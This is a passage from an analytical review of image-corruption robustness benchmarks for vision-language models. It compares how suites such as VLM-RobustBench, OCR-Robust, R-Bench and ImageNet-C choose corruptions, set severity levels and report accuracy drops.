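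Another possible cause is the loss of fine detail. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of small models under corruption, suggests that models that adapt to image size, such as Qwen2.5-VL, may partly compensate for blur, while encoders with a fixed input size, such as SigLIP-400M, lose detail more readily. Gemma 3 uses a variant of SigLIP-400M, and it does lose more than Qwen3-VL to low-level glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation. This is only weak evidence, because the two models also differ in training data and much else. *Edge Reliability Gap* includes a similar caveat about its own comparison.

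This suite tests neither idea directly. One could shift an image sideways by half a patch and change nothing else, so that any drop in accuracy would come from the patch borders. If accuracy held, one could compare blurs that remove the same amount of detail with and without moving pixels.

### Models that reason before answering

Two of the Qwen3-VL models come in a Thinking version. Saxena and colleagues also prompted the ordinary versions to work through each question step by step. The drops below are averages over all 133 settings:

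| Qwen3-VL | MMBench, clean | Mean drop (points) | MMMU-Pro, clean | Mean drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct answer | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

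On MMBench, reasoning makes little difference to clean accuracy or mean drop. On MMMU-Pro, it raises clean accuracy by up to 15 points but also makes the models lose more accuracy on corrupted images. Ranking the models by mean drop would therefore favor the direct-answer versions, even though the 8B Thinking model is still about 11 points more accurate than its direct counterpart on corrupted images.

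The largest drops on MMMU-Pro are 19.1 points for the 4B Thinking model and 23.1 for the 8B, both under "upsample", which leaves them at 24.4% and 26.9%. The direct-answer versions score 24.4% and 23.8% with no picture at all. Reasoning seems to help a model get much more out of a clean picture, but most of that advantage disappears when the picture is badly corrupted. The preprint gives no no-image baseline for the Thinking models, so their Visual Gain is unknown. They may score higher than the direct-answer versions without a picture, in which case the worst corruption could lower their scores by more than the clean picture had raised them.

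## OCR-Robust and TextVQA: questions that require reading

In a blurred photograph of a shop front, the shop is still recognizable, but the name over the door may be unreadable. Letters take up few pixels, and models already do poorly on small things in clean pictures. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven models and found that all did worse as the object or text they were asked about got smaller.

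In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Jiarui Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured how answer size affects accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in everyday photographs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.7% when the answer filled at least 5% of the picture and 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. After the model shrinks the picture to its usual 336 pixels a side, or 576 patches, those small answers cover fewer than three patches, and the letters of an eight-letter word are about 6 pixels wide. When the researchers added an enlarged crop of the answer to the input, the score on small answers rose to 70.0%, so the text was legible in the file but was lost when the model shrank the picture. Any blur or noise in the file makes small text even harder for the model to read.

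Guessing also helps less. According to *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), which introduced TextVQA, a leading VQAv2 model with no text reader scored 13% on the benchmark, compared with 85% for people. A model's accuracy can therefore drop a lot when it can no longer read the text.

### One model on reading and object questions

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, LLaVA-1.5, on 5,000 questions from TextVQA and 12,578 from GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate. It applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images at five severity levels. On clean images, the model's accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. A dash marks a score that the paper plots but does not give as a number.

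| Corruption | TextVQA, level 1 | TextVQA, level 5 | GQA, level 1 | GQA, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 49% | 45% | – | 51% |
| Pixelation | 51% | 45% | 51% | 45% |
| Motion blur | – | 51–52% | – | 53% |
| Contrast | 57.4% | 51.6% | 59% | 52.7% |
| Elastic | – | 51.6% | 58.4% | 49.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 57% | 53% | – | under 50% |
| Impulse noise | – | 53% | – | 50% |
| Frost | – | 53% | – | 53% |
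| Speckle noise | – | 54% | – | 54% |
| Glass blur | – | 56% | 58% | just under 50% |

Zoom blur and pixelation hurt reading most, and zoom blur does two thirds of its damage at the mildest level. Brightness changes do the least harm on both sets.

The paper concludes that blur and snow are worst for reading, and frost and impulse noise are worst for object questions. The scores only partly support this. Frost is the worst weather type on GQA, but the model scores lower under pixelation and elastic warping. The paper also contradicts itself on glass blur. Its summary lists glass blur among the most damaging corruptions for TextVQA, but its section on blur shows the model scoring 56% under the strongest setting, the best result of any blur.

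Usama and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. An image is a sum of low frequencies (gradual changes across the frame) and high frequencies (sharp edges and fine texture). The vision encoder mixes information from different patches through self-attention, a weighted average that smooths out fine detail. They infer from this that LLaVA relies on low frequencies. It should then cope with brightness changes and JPEG compression, which leave low frequencies intact, but suffer from impulse noise and snow, which add sharp specks.

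The same premise also supports the opposite predictions. An encoder that averages away fine detail should average away the specks too, and blur, which mainly removes high frequencies, should do almost no harm, but defocus blur lowers the model's score by about 7 points. Usama and colleagues don't measure how much each frequency band contributes to the answers or test any other encoder design. Removing one frequency band at a time would be a fairly easy test.

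In the table, LLaVA loses less on TextVQA than on GQA under almost every corruption, which is strange because corruption should make small letters especially hard to read. The prompt may be responsible. According to *Cobra* (2024), LLaVA's default TextVQA prompt adds text from an optical character recognition (OCR) program after the question. If Usama and colleagues used this prompt with text taken from the clean photographs, the model could copy the answer from the prompt even when the image was badly corrupted. They don't mention doing so, but their score on clean images is about 10 points above the 47.8% that Zhang and colleagues got without the added text. More lenient marking could also explain that gap, since Usama and colleagues accept a match with any one of the human answers.

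Lenient marking can't easily explain why the score holds up under blur, though. The ordinary LLaVA-1.5 of Parikh and colleagues, whose latent denoising test used the same two question sets, scored 46.1% on clean TextVQA pictures and 24.8% under level 5 blur. These are the accuracy drops of their models without denoising, in points at level 5:

| Model | Question set | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
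|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | TextVQA | 46.1% | 11.1 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| | OCRBench (reading) | 31.4% | 15.6 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| | ChartQA (charts) | 18.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| | GQA | 61.9% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | TextVQA | 81.8% | 47.7 | 47.9 | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| | OCRBench (reading) | 82.3% | 50.6 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 35.3 |
| | ChartQA (charts) | 83.0% | 59.6 | 60.3 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
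| | GQA | 60.2% | 12.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Blur lowers LLaVA's score by about four times as many points on TextVQA as on GQA, and Qwen2.5-VL's by more than five times as many. LLaVA's small drops on charts mean little because it could hardly read clean charts. I trust these figures more than the earlier ones for judging how corruption affects reading.

### The pilot behind OCR-Robust

Cheng and colleagues released OCR-Robust in June 2026. Its 812 questions require a model to read something and then reason about it. The first part, OCR1.0, has 482 questions on documents, street scenes, receipts, screenshots, handwriting and mathematics problems, some of them in Chinese. The second, OCR2.0, has 150 on charts, 100 on tables and 80 on geometry diagrams. Three commercial models wrote many of the OCR1.0 questions, and people checked them. Reviewers were supposed to keep only questions that need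 the text in the picture, but GPT-5.4 answered about 17% without the picture, often because a geometry or mathematics question already included the numbers needed.

To choose the corruptions, the researchers ran a pilot with 18 candidates, six models and 100 questions from another test, OCR-Reasoning. They set four strengths for each candidate with LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two pictures look. If $r_{m,c,s}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that model $m$ keeps under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the two main criteria are

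$$\text{MRD}(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{m,s}\,(1-r_{m,c,s}),\qquad \text{SEP}(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{s,\;i<j}\,|r_{i,c,s}-r_{j,c,s}|.$$

MRD is the mean relative drop. SEP, or separability, is the average gap between two models. A third criterion, MON, is the share of increases in corruption strength at which a model did not improve.

| Corruption | MRD | SEP | MON | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
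| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | no |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | yes |
| Elastic | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | yes |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | yes |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | yes |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | yes |
| Shot noise | 0.091 | 0.253 | 0.667 | no |
| Brightness | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.667 | no |
| Fog | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.611 | no |

Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation because it destroys the text. They kept glass blur as "non-destructive", although its mean drop is almost the same as pixelation's. They then picked five of the remaining corruptions one at a time, with variety as one criterion.

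Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of a picture apart, barely separates the models. Its SEP is 0.112, and chance alone would produce about 0.1 on 100 questions if models have 50% clean accuracy and a fifth of their answers change between right and wrong. It was selected because it covers a different kind of damage. When the researchers redrew the 100 questions at random 1,000 times and repeated the selection, elastic warping was chosen in 98% of the runs and colour shift in 44%.

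### Retention and the worst case

The finished suite applies the five corruptions at three levels each, with strengths mostly set in pixels: 2 to 3 for the radius of glass blur, 3 to 5 for colour shift, 5 to 7 for the length of motion blur. Write $A_{c,s}$ for a model's accuracy under one of these 15 settings. Relative Corruption Retention (RCR) and Worst-Case Retention (WCR) are

$$\text{RCR}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\min\!\Big(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}},1\Big),\qquad \text{WCR}=\frac{\min_{c,s}A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

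Apart from the cap at 1, RCR is 1 minus the average relative drop. The Corruption Robustness Index combines the two with clean accuracy, written as a fraction:

$$\text{CRI}=\sqrt[3]{A_{\text{clean}}\cdot\text{RCR}\cdot\text{WCR}}.$$

WCR is a useful addition because a good average can hide very poor performance in one setting. But it also reflects chance. If corruption only reshuffled a tenth of the answers on OCR2.0, the lowest of 15 scores would still be about 2 points below the clean score.

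Over all 18 systems, RCR averages 0.94 on OCR1.0 and 0.91 on OCR2.0, so the average relative drops are about 6% and 9%. WCR averages 0.83 and 0.68. Multiplying both by clean accuracy turns them back into scores:

| Accuracy: clean / average / worst | OCR1.0 | OCR2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 / 79.6 / 74.3 | 71.5 / 70.1 / 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 / 68.0 / 59.7 | 71.8 / 62.9 / 51.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 / 59.7 / 53.4 | 49.7 / 46.3 / 37.9 |
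| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 / 76.6 / 69.7 | 78.2 / 69.7 / 48.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 62.9 / 58.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 57.9 / 40.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 55.8 / 52.4 / 46.8 | 55.5 / 50.6 / 40.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9 / 47.7 / 39.8 | 26.4 / 25.9 / 21.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the best clean score on charts, tables and diagrams, nearly 7 points above Gemini-3-Flash, but its worst-case score is almost 13 points below Gemini-3-Flash's. Its CRI on OCR2.0 is still 0.758, well above GPT-5.1's 0.706, although GPT-5.1 keeps more of its accuracy on both retention measures. Clean accuracy makes up a third of the index, so CRI is better read as a general quality score than as a measure of robustness.

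The last row is a pipeline in which a program extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from that text without seeing the image. The pipeline has the highest RCR on OCR2.0, 0.982, because it answers so few questions about clean images correctly.

The two Gemini entries support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that closed models are the most robust, but GPT-5.2 does not. It keeps less of its accuracy than the average system on both parts, and its lead comes from its clean accuracy. Asking a model to reason step by step raised WCR in five of the six cases in their comparison of three models on both parts, although they report that it improves accuracy but not the worst case. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on OCR2.0, where WCR fell from 0.632 to 0.594. Its worst-case accuracy still rose from 31% to 45%, because its clean accuracy rose from 49% to 76%. The standard prompt forbids any explanation,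 which makes most of the clean scores lower than they could be.

The finding that charts and tables are more fragile than documents is better supported, because every system except the pipeline with GPT-5.1 has a lower WCR on OCR2.0. Colour shift causes much of the loss, removing over 40% of some models' clean accuracy at the highest level. Charts often use colour to match a line to its label, and shifting the colour layers splits a thin line into offset coloured copies. Image size may also contribute, because scanned pages are often much larger than chart images, so a 5-pixel shift is smaller relative to the letters on a page than to those in a chart label. The paper doesn't separate the two causes.

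### What choosing for separation does to the average

Photos of receipts taken indoors are far more likely to suffer from dim light, low contrast or glare than from snow. In the pilot, those three kinds of damage reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 7% relative to clean images, compared with 30% for the five chosen corruptions and 18% for all 18 candidates. Choosing those five therefore made the pilot's average drop two thirds larger without any change in the models, much as Bench-C's choice of questions enlarges its drops. Cheng and colleagues say they don't aim to simulate real damage, so the selection isn't an error, but it means 1 − RCR can't be read as the loss a user should expect.

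As in Bench-C, the selection should give a clearer ranking with less computing. Corruptions with a high SEP separate the models more, so fewer questions are needed to rank them. However, the ranking applies only to the selected corruptions. Shot noise was left out, although it separated the pilot models better than three of the five chosen corruptions, so reading badly in grainy pictures doesn't lower a model's score on OCR-Robust.

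There is also a question of whether the pilot's results carried over. The five pilot models that appear in the final ranking lose 7% on OCR1.0 and 12% on OCR2.0, far from the pilot's 30%, so either the final strengths are milder or the questions are less sensitive. A side experiment on pairs of corruptions makes it possible to work out what each one did to GPT-5.1 alone on OCR1.0 at medium strength:

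| Corruption | Pilot MRD (six models) | GPT-5.1's accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 2.7 |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0 |
| Elastic | 0.310 | 0 |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 4.6 |
| Snow | 0.217 | 3.9 |

Glass blur was chosen because it had the greatest impact in the pilot, but it had no effect here. Neither GPT-5.1 nor Gemini was in the pilot. The 13 systems outside the pilot lose less than the five pilot models, 5% against 7% on OCR1.0 and 7% against 12% on OCR2.0. Both groups are small and contain quite different systems, but one would expect a gap in this direction if the researchers had picked corruptions to which the pilot models happened to be sensitive. MMCBench had the same problem with its hard images.

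Most pairs of corruptions lowered accuracy by about the sum of their separate drops. The exception was pixelation with snow, which lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with a sum of 6.6. That difference would not show up in R-Bench and other suites that apply one corruption at a time.

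## How the suites choose corruptions and set severity

The eight suites differ in which corruptions they include and how severe those corruptions are.

| Suite | Corruptions | Families | Levels | What fixes the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 | noise, blur, weather, digital | 5 | a list of values in the code |
| MMCBench | 29 | the same four, plus arithmetic, geometric, edge | 2 | values in the code, absent from the paper |
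| Visual Robustness Benchmark | 14 | noise, blur, weather, digital | 5 | ImageNet-C and the imgaug library |
| R-Bench | 33 | blur, luminance, colour, spatial, noise, compression, photographed | 3 | what people notice, and what misleads them |
| MLLM-IC | 40 | blur, noise, weather, compression, occlusion, colour, texture, shape, geometric | 5 | parameter ranges cut into five, some with a human ceiling |
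| Bench-C | 19 | photometric, blur, noise, weather, digital | 5 | ImageNet-C's convention |
| MMD-Bench | 16 | capture, transmission, environment, editing | 3 | the makers' view of how much detail survives |
| VLM-RobustBench | 49 | nine graded families, plus on-off changes | 3 (on-off: 1) | its own list of values |
| OCR-Robust | 5 | blur, warping, colour, weather | 3 | its own list of values, meant to keep text legible at the lower levels |

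A suite with more corruption types is not necessarily harder, because some types lower scores much more than others. The eleven models tested in MLLM-IC lost an average of 9.9 points to blur but 1.8 to colour changes. Four of ImageNet-C's 15 types are blurs, while VLM-RobustBench's 42 graded types include five blurs and ten changes of colour and tone. If each type lowered those eleven models' scores by its family's average in MLLM-IC, their average loss would be about 6.5 points on ImageNet-C's list and about 4.4 on VLM-RobustBench's (leaving out "upsample", which has no clear counterpart). The estimate is rough, but it means that two suites can produce quite different average drops for equally fragile models.

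### Four ways to draw up the list

The easiest way to choose corruptions is to copy them from ImageNet-C. The Visual Robustness Benchmark took all its types from ImageNet-C's main and extra lists, and Bench-C has as many types as the two lists combined. Copying saves work and allows comparison with years of results on classifiers. But ImageNet-C dates from 2018 and has no watermarks, glare or missing image blocks, so a suite that only copies it lacks them too.

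Suites that copy their corruptions from earlier benchmarks usually also apply them one at a time. Sui and colleagues defend this because combining corruptions makes it hard to tell which one changed an answer. *ChEF* (2023), an earlier framework for testing multimodal models, instead stacked corruptions from five categories on each picture, each at a random strength, and also corrupted the text of the question. This takes fewer runs than testing each corruption separately and is probably closer to a bad photograph, but nobody can trace the resulting score to a particular corruption.

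MMCBench and VLM-RobustBench extended the ImageNet-C list of corruptions with stock operations from image software. Much of this software is made for augmenting training images, so some models may have trained on the same operations. Some of these operations, such as flips and colour inversion, can also change the right answer.

R-Bench and MMD-Bench choose corruptions by tracing a photograph's path from the scene to the model, so each corruption has a plausible cause. However, this method does not account for how often each corruption occurs. R-Bench gives swapped image blocks the same weight as JPEG compression, though most phone users see JPEG compression every day and may never see swapped blocks.

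OCR-Robust chose its five corruptions partly for how well they separated its pilot models. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of five would have worked about as well. A list chosen this way is the least suitable of the four kinds for estimating how a model will perform on ordinary poor-quality images.

### The levels that others inherit

In ImageNet-C, a severity level is a position in a list of five values. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, gives these values for images of ordinary size:

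| Corruption | Parameter | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, on a 0–1 scale | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | light level (lower is noisier) | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of pixels replaced | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Defocus blur | radius in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contrast | share kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
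| JPEG | quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixelation | share of width kept | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

For these types, each step is more of the same damage. That is not true of every type:

- **Saturation** at levels 1 and 2 multiplies the intensity of the colours by 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves the picture almost grey. Levels 3 to 5 multiply it by 2, 5 and 20, which makes the picture garish.
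- **Spatter** puts water on the picture at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5.
- **Elastic warping** of a 224-pixel image smooths its random shifts over 157 pixels at level 1 and 18 at level 2, but over only about 2 pixels from level 3 on. The first level bends the picture gently, and the last three scramble it locally.

A model that does better at level 3 of saturation than at level 2 may handle oversaturated images better than grey ones. The Visual Robustness Benchmark includes all three types and scores each model by fitting a straight line to its errors across severity levels, so for these types the slope mixes two kinds of damage.

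### Levels set by human perception

R-Bench defines its three corruption strengths by their effect on a human viewer. At low strength, people can only just tell the damaged picture from the clean one. At mid strength, the content looks different but people still understand it. Li and colleagues say that at high strength, the damage is severe enough to mislead viewers, for example into miscounting the people in a scene.

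At high severity, a model may answer incorrectly because the corruption has removed the information it needs, while the answer key still describes the clean image. If a test has 100 four-option questions and corruption makes 20 of them unanswerable, a perfect model would answer the other 80 correctly and guess 5 of the 20 correctly on average, for a score of 85. A model that scores 68 is 17 points below that, although it is 32 points below 100.

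R-Bench's human participants did about equally well at all three corruption strengths, so corruption may rarely make questions unanswerable, unless the questions at high strength happened to be easier. Scoring models only on questions that people still answer correctly from the corrupted image would exclude unanswerable questions. MMD-Bench would benefit from the same check, since its "hard" setting makes many details unrecoverable.

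MLLM-IC sets a lower maximum severity. According to the supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, if a parameter has no natural maximum, level 5 is the highest value at which people still recognise the picture, and the other levels divide the range below it. If a parameter has a fixed range, the five levels divide that range, and the supplement doesn't mention checking them with people.

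A street is recognisable long after its signs have become unreadable, so a severity limit that only keeps pictures recognisable still allows some questions that can't be answered. Similar steps in a corruption's setting also don't produce similar steps in difficulty. When VLM-RobustBench's pixelation keeps 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of the picture's width, the InternVL3.5 models lose 0.6, 1.6 and 13.0 points respectively.

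People also judge image distortions imprecisely. In *DistortBench*, Goyal and colleagues tested whether people and models can identify distortions without seeing the clean picture. On four-option questions, the average person scored 60.2% and the best of 18 models scored 61.9%. DistortBench takes the severity levels for 25 of its 27 distortions from KADID-10k, an image-quality research dataset. R-Bench also based its visual groups on KADID-10k.

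### Equal visible damage, unequal harm

The OCR-Robust pilot set severity with the LPIPS network instead of a human viewer, adjusting all 18 candidate corruptions to the same four distances from the clean image: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The 18 types would have done similar harm at each distance if only visible difference mattered.

With corruption strengths matched by LPIPS, pixelation removed 46% of the models' clean accuracy on average, while frost removed 2%. The four blurs averaged 31% and the three kinds of noise 12%. Because the strengths were matched, this is better evidence than most of the suites offer that the kind of corruption matters apart from its strength. However, the test used only 100 questions, all of which require reading, where blur should be especially harmful, and LPIPS scores for noise may differ from people's judgments.

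The finished OCR-Robust suite does not use these matched distances. Its levels are close together, with motion blurs of 5, 6 and 7 pixels, while VLM-RobustBench uses 5, 9 and 15. If the two suites measure blur length the same way, OCR-Robust's strongest motion blur is weaker than VLM-RobustBench's middle one.

### How severe is "high" in VLM-RobustBench?

*VLM-RobustBench* reuses many of ImageNet-C's corruption types but sets its own levels. The paper says that the levels suit the testing of multimodal models, without describing how Saxena and colleagues arrived at them. It does print one parameter for each graded corruption, so readers can place many of them on ImageNet-C's scale, assuming that parameters with the same name work in the same way:

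| Corruption | Low / mid / high | Where "high" falls in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.10 | between levels 1 and 2 |
| JPEG quality | 80 / 50 / 20 | between levels 1 and 2 |
| Zoom blur, largest enlargement | 2% / 6% / 10% | level 1 |
| Speckle noise, standard deviation | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.25 | between levels 2 and 3 |
| Defocus blur, radius | 1 / 3 / 5 | between levels 2 and 3 |
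| Shot noise, light level | 25 / 10 / 5 | level 4 |
| Contrast, share kept | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | level 4 |
| Pixelation, share kept | 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.2 | beyond level 5 |

The paper's "high" Gaussian noise has a standard deviation only about a quarter of that at ImageNet-C's level 5, and its "high" JPEG setting is milder than ImageNet-C's level 2. Small losses at these settings show that models tolerate fairly mild noise and compression, which undermines part of the paper's main claim, that models often cope well with severe photometric damage.

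Shot noise is the only kind of noise that reaches level 4, and Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 lose more than 12 points under it. In the latent denoising study by Parikh and colleagues, an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL lost 23 points on VQAv2 under level 5 noise. The models and questions differ, but the study's result makes it unlikely that severe noise is harmless.

Other photometric changes support the claim better. Cutting contrast to a tenth also matches level 4, and it is not among the five most harmful settings for any of the nine models on MMBench. Darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness costs 1.6 points on average. (For the Qwen3-VL family the paper prints a drop of 4.0 points, but by its own count only about 3% of those models' answers changed from right to wrong, so that figure must be too high.)

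The comparison also strengthens the other half of the claim, that models are spatially fragile. Zoom blur lowers scores by 10 to 13 points at a strength equivalent to level 1 in ImageNet-C. The pixelation result weakens it, because the losses of 6 to 13 points come from a setting harsher than any in ImageNet-C. The table omits elastic warping because the paper doesn't report its smoothing width.

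A fair test of the whole claim would run noise at 0.38 and JPEG at quality 7 on the same questions. Until then, the evidence supports the models' tolerance of changes in tone, but it is uncertain whether they tolerate severe noise and compression.

### One blur radius on two sizes of picture

All these comparisons assume images of similar size. ImageNet-C's functions were written for small images, and PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, which packages them, expects 224×224 pixels. A defocus blur with a radius of 10 pixels spreads each point over a disc about 20 pixels wide. That disc covers 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image, enough to obscure a face in a group photograph, but only 0.9% of the width of a 2,240-pixel image. If the model then shrinks the larger image to 224 pixels, the blur radius shrinks to 1 pixel, a third of the level 1 setting.

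The values that YAMLE uses for smaller images show how far the settings have to move to keep up. These are the level 5 settings:

| | 224-pixel image | 64-pixel image | 32-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus radius | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Radius as share of width | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| JPEG quality | 7 | 25 | 40 |
| Pixelation, share kept | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

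The defocus radius stays close to one twentieth of the image width, but the code uses a single set of values from 65 pixels upwards, so the radius stops scaling with image size. Keeping the same proportion on a 2,240-pixel photograph would require a radius of about 100.

Noise also weakens when a model shrinks a picture. Reducing the width and height to a quarter averages every 16 pixels into one, which cuts independent noise to about a quarter of its original strength. Level 5 noise of 0.38 becomes roughly 0.095, slightly above level 1. Pixelation is set as a proportion of image size, but the same setting still leaves more detail in a larger picture. Keeping a quarter of the width leaves 56 blocks across a 224-pixel image and 560 across a 2,240-pixel one.

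Blur and noise weaken as pictures get larger, but changes in contrast and brightness don't, because they alter every pixel in the same way. Picture size therefore affects how the corruptions rank as well as how far scores drop, with blur and noise ranking lower on larger pictures and tone changes ranking higher. A suite can avoid most of this by resizing all pictures before corrupting them, as MMCBench did at 384 pixels, or by setting blur widths as a share of the picture's width.

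### M-VQA and its levels 4 to 8

A 2026 challenge at ACM Multimedia uses another scale. According to the dataset's description, AIBench's *M-VQA* has 400 original pictures and 12,000 distorted ones, made with 30 distortion types at five levels numbered 4 to 8. The numbering suggests that the organisers omitted the three mildest levels of a longer scale. If so, the average drop in score on M-VQA excludes the mild distortions that make the average drop smaller on other suites. Its level 4 also has no known relation to ImageNet-C's level 4.

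The total of 12,000 equals 400 pictures times 30 distortions, so each picture probably appears once under each distortion, at only one of the five levels. Each combination of distortion and level would then have about 80 pictures. As in R-Bench, comparing levels would also mean comparing different questions.

### When damage raises the score

Xing and colleagues reported in June 2025 that damaging an image sometimes seems to make questions about it easier, which they call the visual-quality paradox. This conflicts with the assumption behind severity levels, that damage makes questions harder. The team applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images in several question sets, including MathVista (mathematics with figures), ScienceQA (school science) and TextVQA. The results below are averages over the five corruptions, and the tables don't give the severity level.

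| Accuracy, clean → damaged | MathVista | ScienceQA, questions with pictures | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 23.3% → 24.4% | 64.9% → 64.6% | 58.2% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 26.5% → 28.0% | 71.3% → 71.7% | 63.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 61.6% → 57.0% | 79.3% → 76.0% | 77.9% → 63.9% |

The largest gain in these columns is 4.2 points, for LLaVA-1.6 on MathVista under fog. Every model gets worse at reading, and Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the three, doesn't improve in any column. LLaVA-1.6's average gain on ScienceQA is 0.35 points, or about 7 questions out of 2,017 (the test size consistent with the scores), so it could easily be due to chance.

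Xing and colleagues suggest that damaging an image suppresses irrelevant detail and helps a model focus. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention over ScienceQA pictures generally became more concentrated as the damage increased, but its average accuracy on those picture questions fell slightly.

A simpler explanation is that damage reshuffles answers, and a model that gets most questions wrong has more to gain from reshuffling. In Bench-C, corruption turned 23.2% of right answers wrong and 10.0% of wrong answers right. If $a$ is clean accuracy and those rates applied everywhere, the change in accuracy would be

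$$0.100\,(1-a)-0.232\,a,$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is below about 30%. For the three models on MathVista, the formula gives a gain of 2.3 points, a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 10.4. The measured changes were +1.1, +1.5 and −4.6. The rates come from other models and from questions selected for instability, so the sizes mean little, but the formula gets the direction right for all three without assuming that any model saw better.

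VLM-RobustBench's results fit this explanation. The models it tests answer 85% to 91% of the clean MMBench questions correctly, and the few corruptions that help on average, such as the mildest Gaussian noise, add only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Saxena and colleagues note that these gains may be due to chance.

Some of the runs behind the paradox also look faulty. Two Phi models have identical scores on foggy and clean images in every category of MathVista and MMMU, which suggests that the fog was never applied. Xing and colleagues also tried repairing the corrupted images with restoration programs and concluded that repair often fails to help. But after repair, Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's image questions for every corruption and every program, which is much more likely to be the result of a broken setup than of bad repairs.

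Their remedy learns to blur or sharpen each picture slightly before the model answers, and it raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MMMU from 28.7% to 31.4%. It also retunes the first layers of the vision encoder, so the gain doesn't show that the model performs better with a different picture quality.

Following each question through rising severity would help separate real improvement from reshuffled answers. If fog really helped a model with a diagram, the model should still answer correctly in slightly thicker fog. In Bench-C, Sui and colleagues distinguish corrections that last up to level 5 from those that disappear again, and the lasting ones have more support in the models' option probabilities.

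## How the reported accuracy drops compare

In the tests by Ishmam and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 0.798 on clean VQAv2 images and 0.725 on average under corruption. That is a loss of 7.3 points, a relative drop of 9%, or a 36% rise in errors (from 20.2% to 27.5%). The printed average also counts the clean images as a sixth severity level, and leaving them out makes every figure larger:

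| LLaVA-1.5, 13B, on VQAv2 | As printed | Levels 1–5 only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Relative drop | 9% | 11% |
| Rise in errors | 36% | 43% |
| Share lost above a text-only score of 33.4% | 16% | 19% |

All eight figures come from the same set of answers by the same model. Two papers that each report a single percentage may therefore seem to agree or disagree when they don't.

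### ChEF and the correction for guessing

The last row of that table subtracts what a model could score without seeing the image. In November 2023, *ChEF* used a simpler version of this idea, Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice (RRM), which subtracts the score from random guessing:

$$\text{RRM}=\frac{A_{\text{corr}}-A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{guess}}}.$$

A model gets 100% if corruption doesn't lower its accuracy and 0% if corruption lowers its accuracy to the level of guessing. Guessing is 35.8% accurate on ScienceQA and 27.6% accurate on MMBench.

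Correcting for guessing can change which of two drops is larger. Shikra, an early assistant, lost 6.0 points on ScienceQA (45.2% to 39.2%) and 11.2 on MMBench (63.3% to 52.1%). But its original ScienceQA score was barely above guessing, so it lost 64% of its margin over guessing on ScienceQA and 31% on MMBench.

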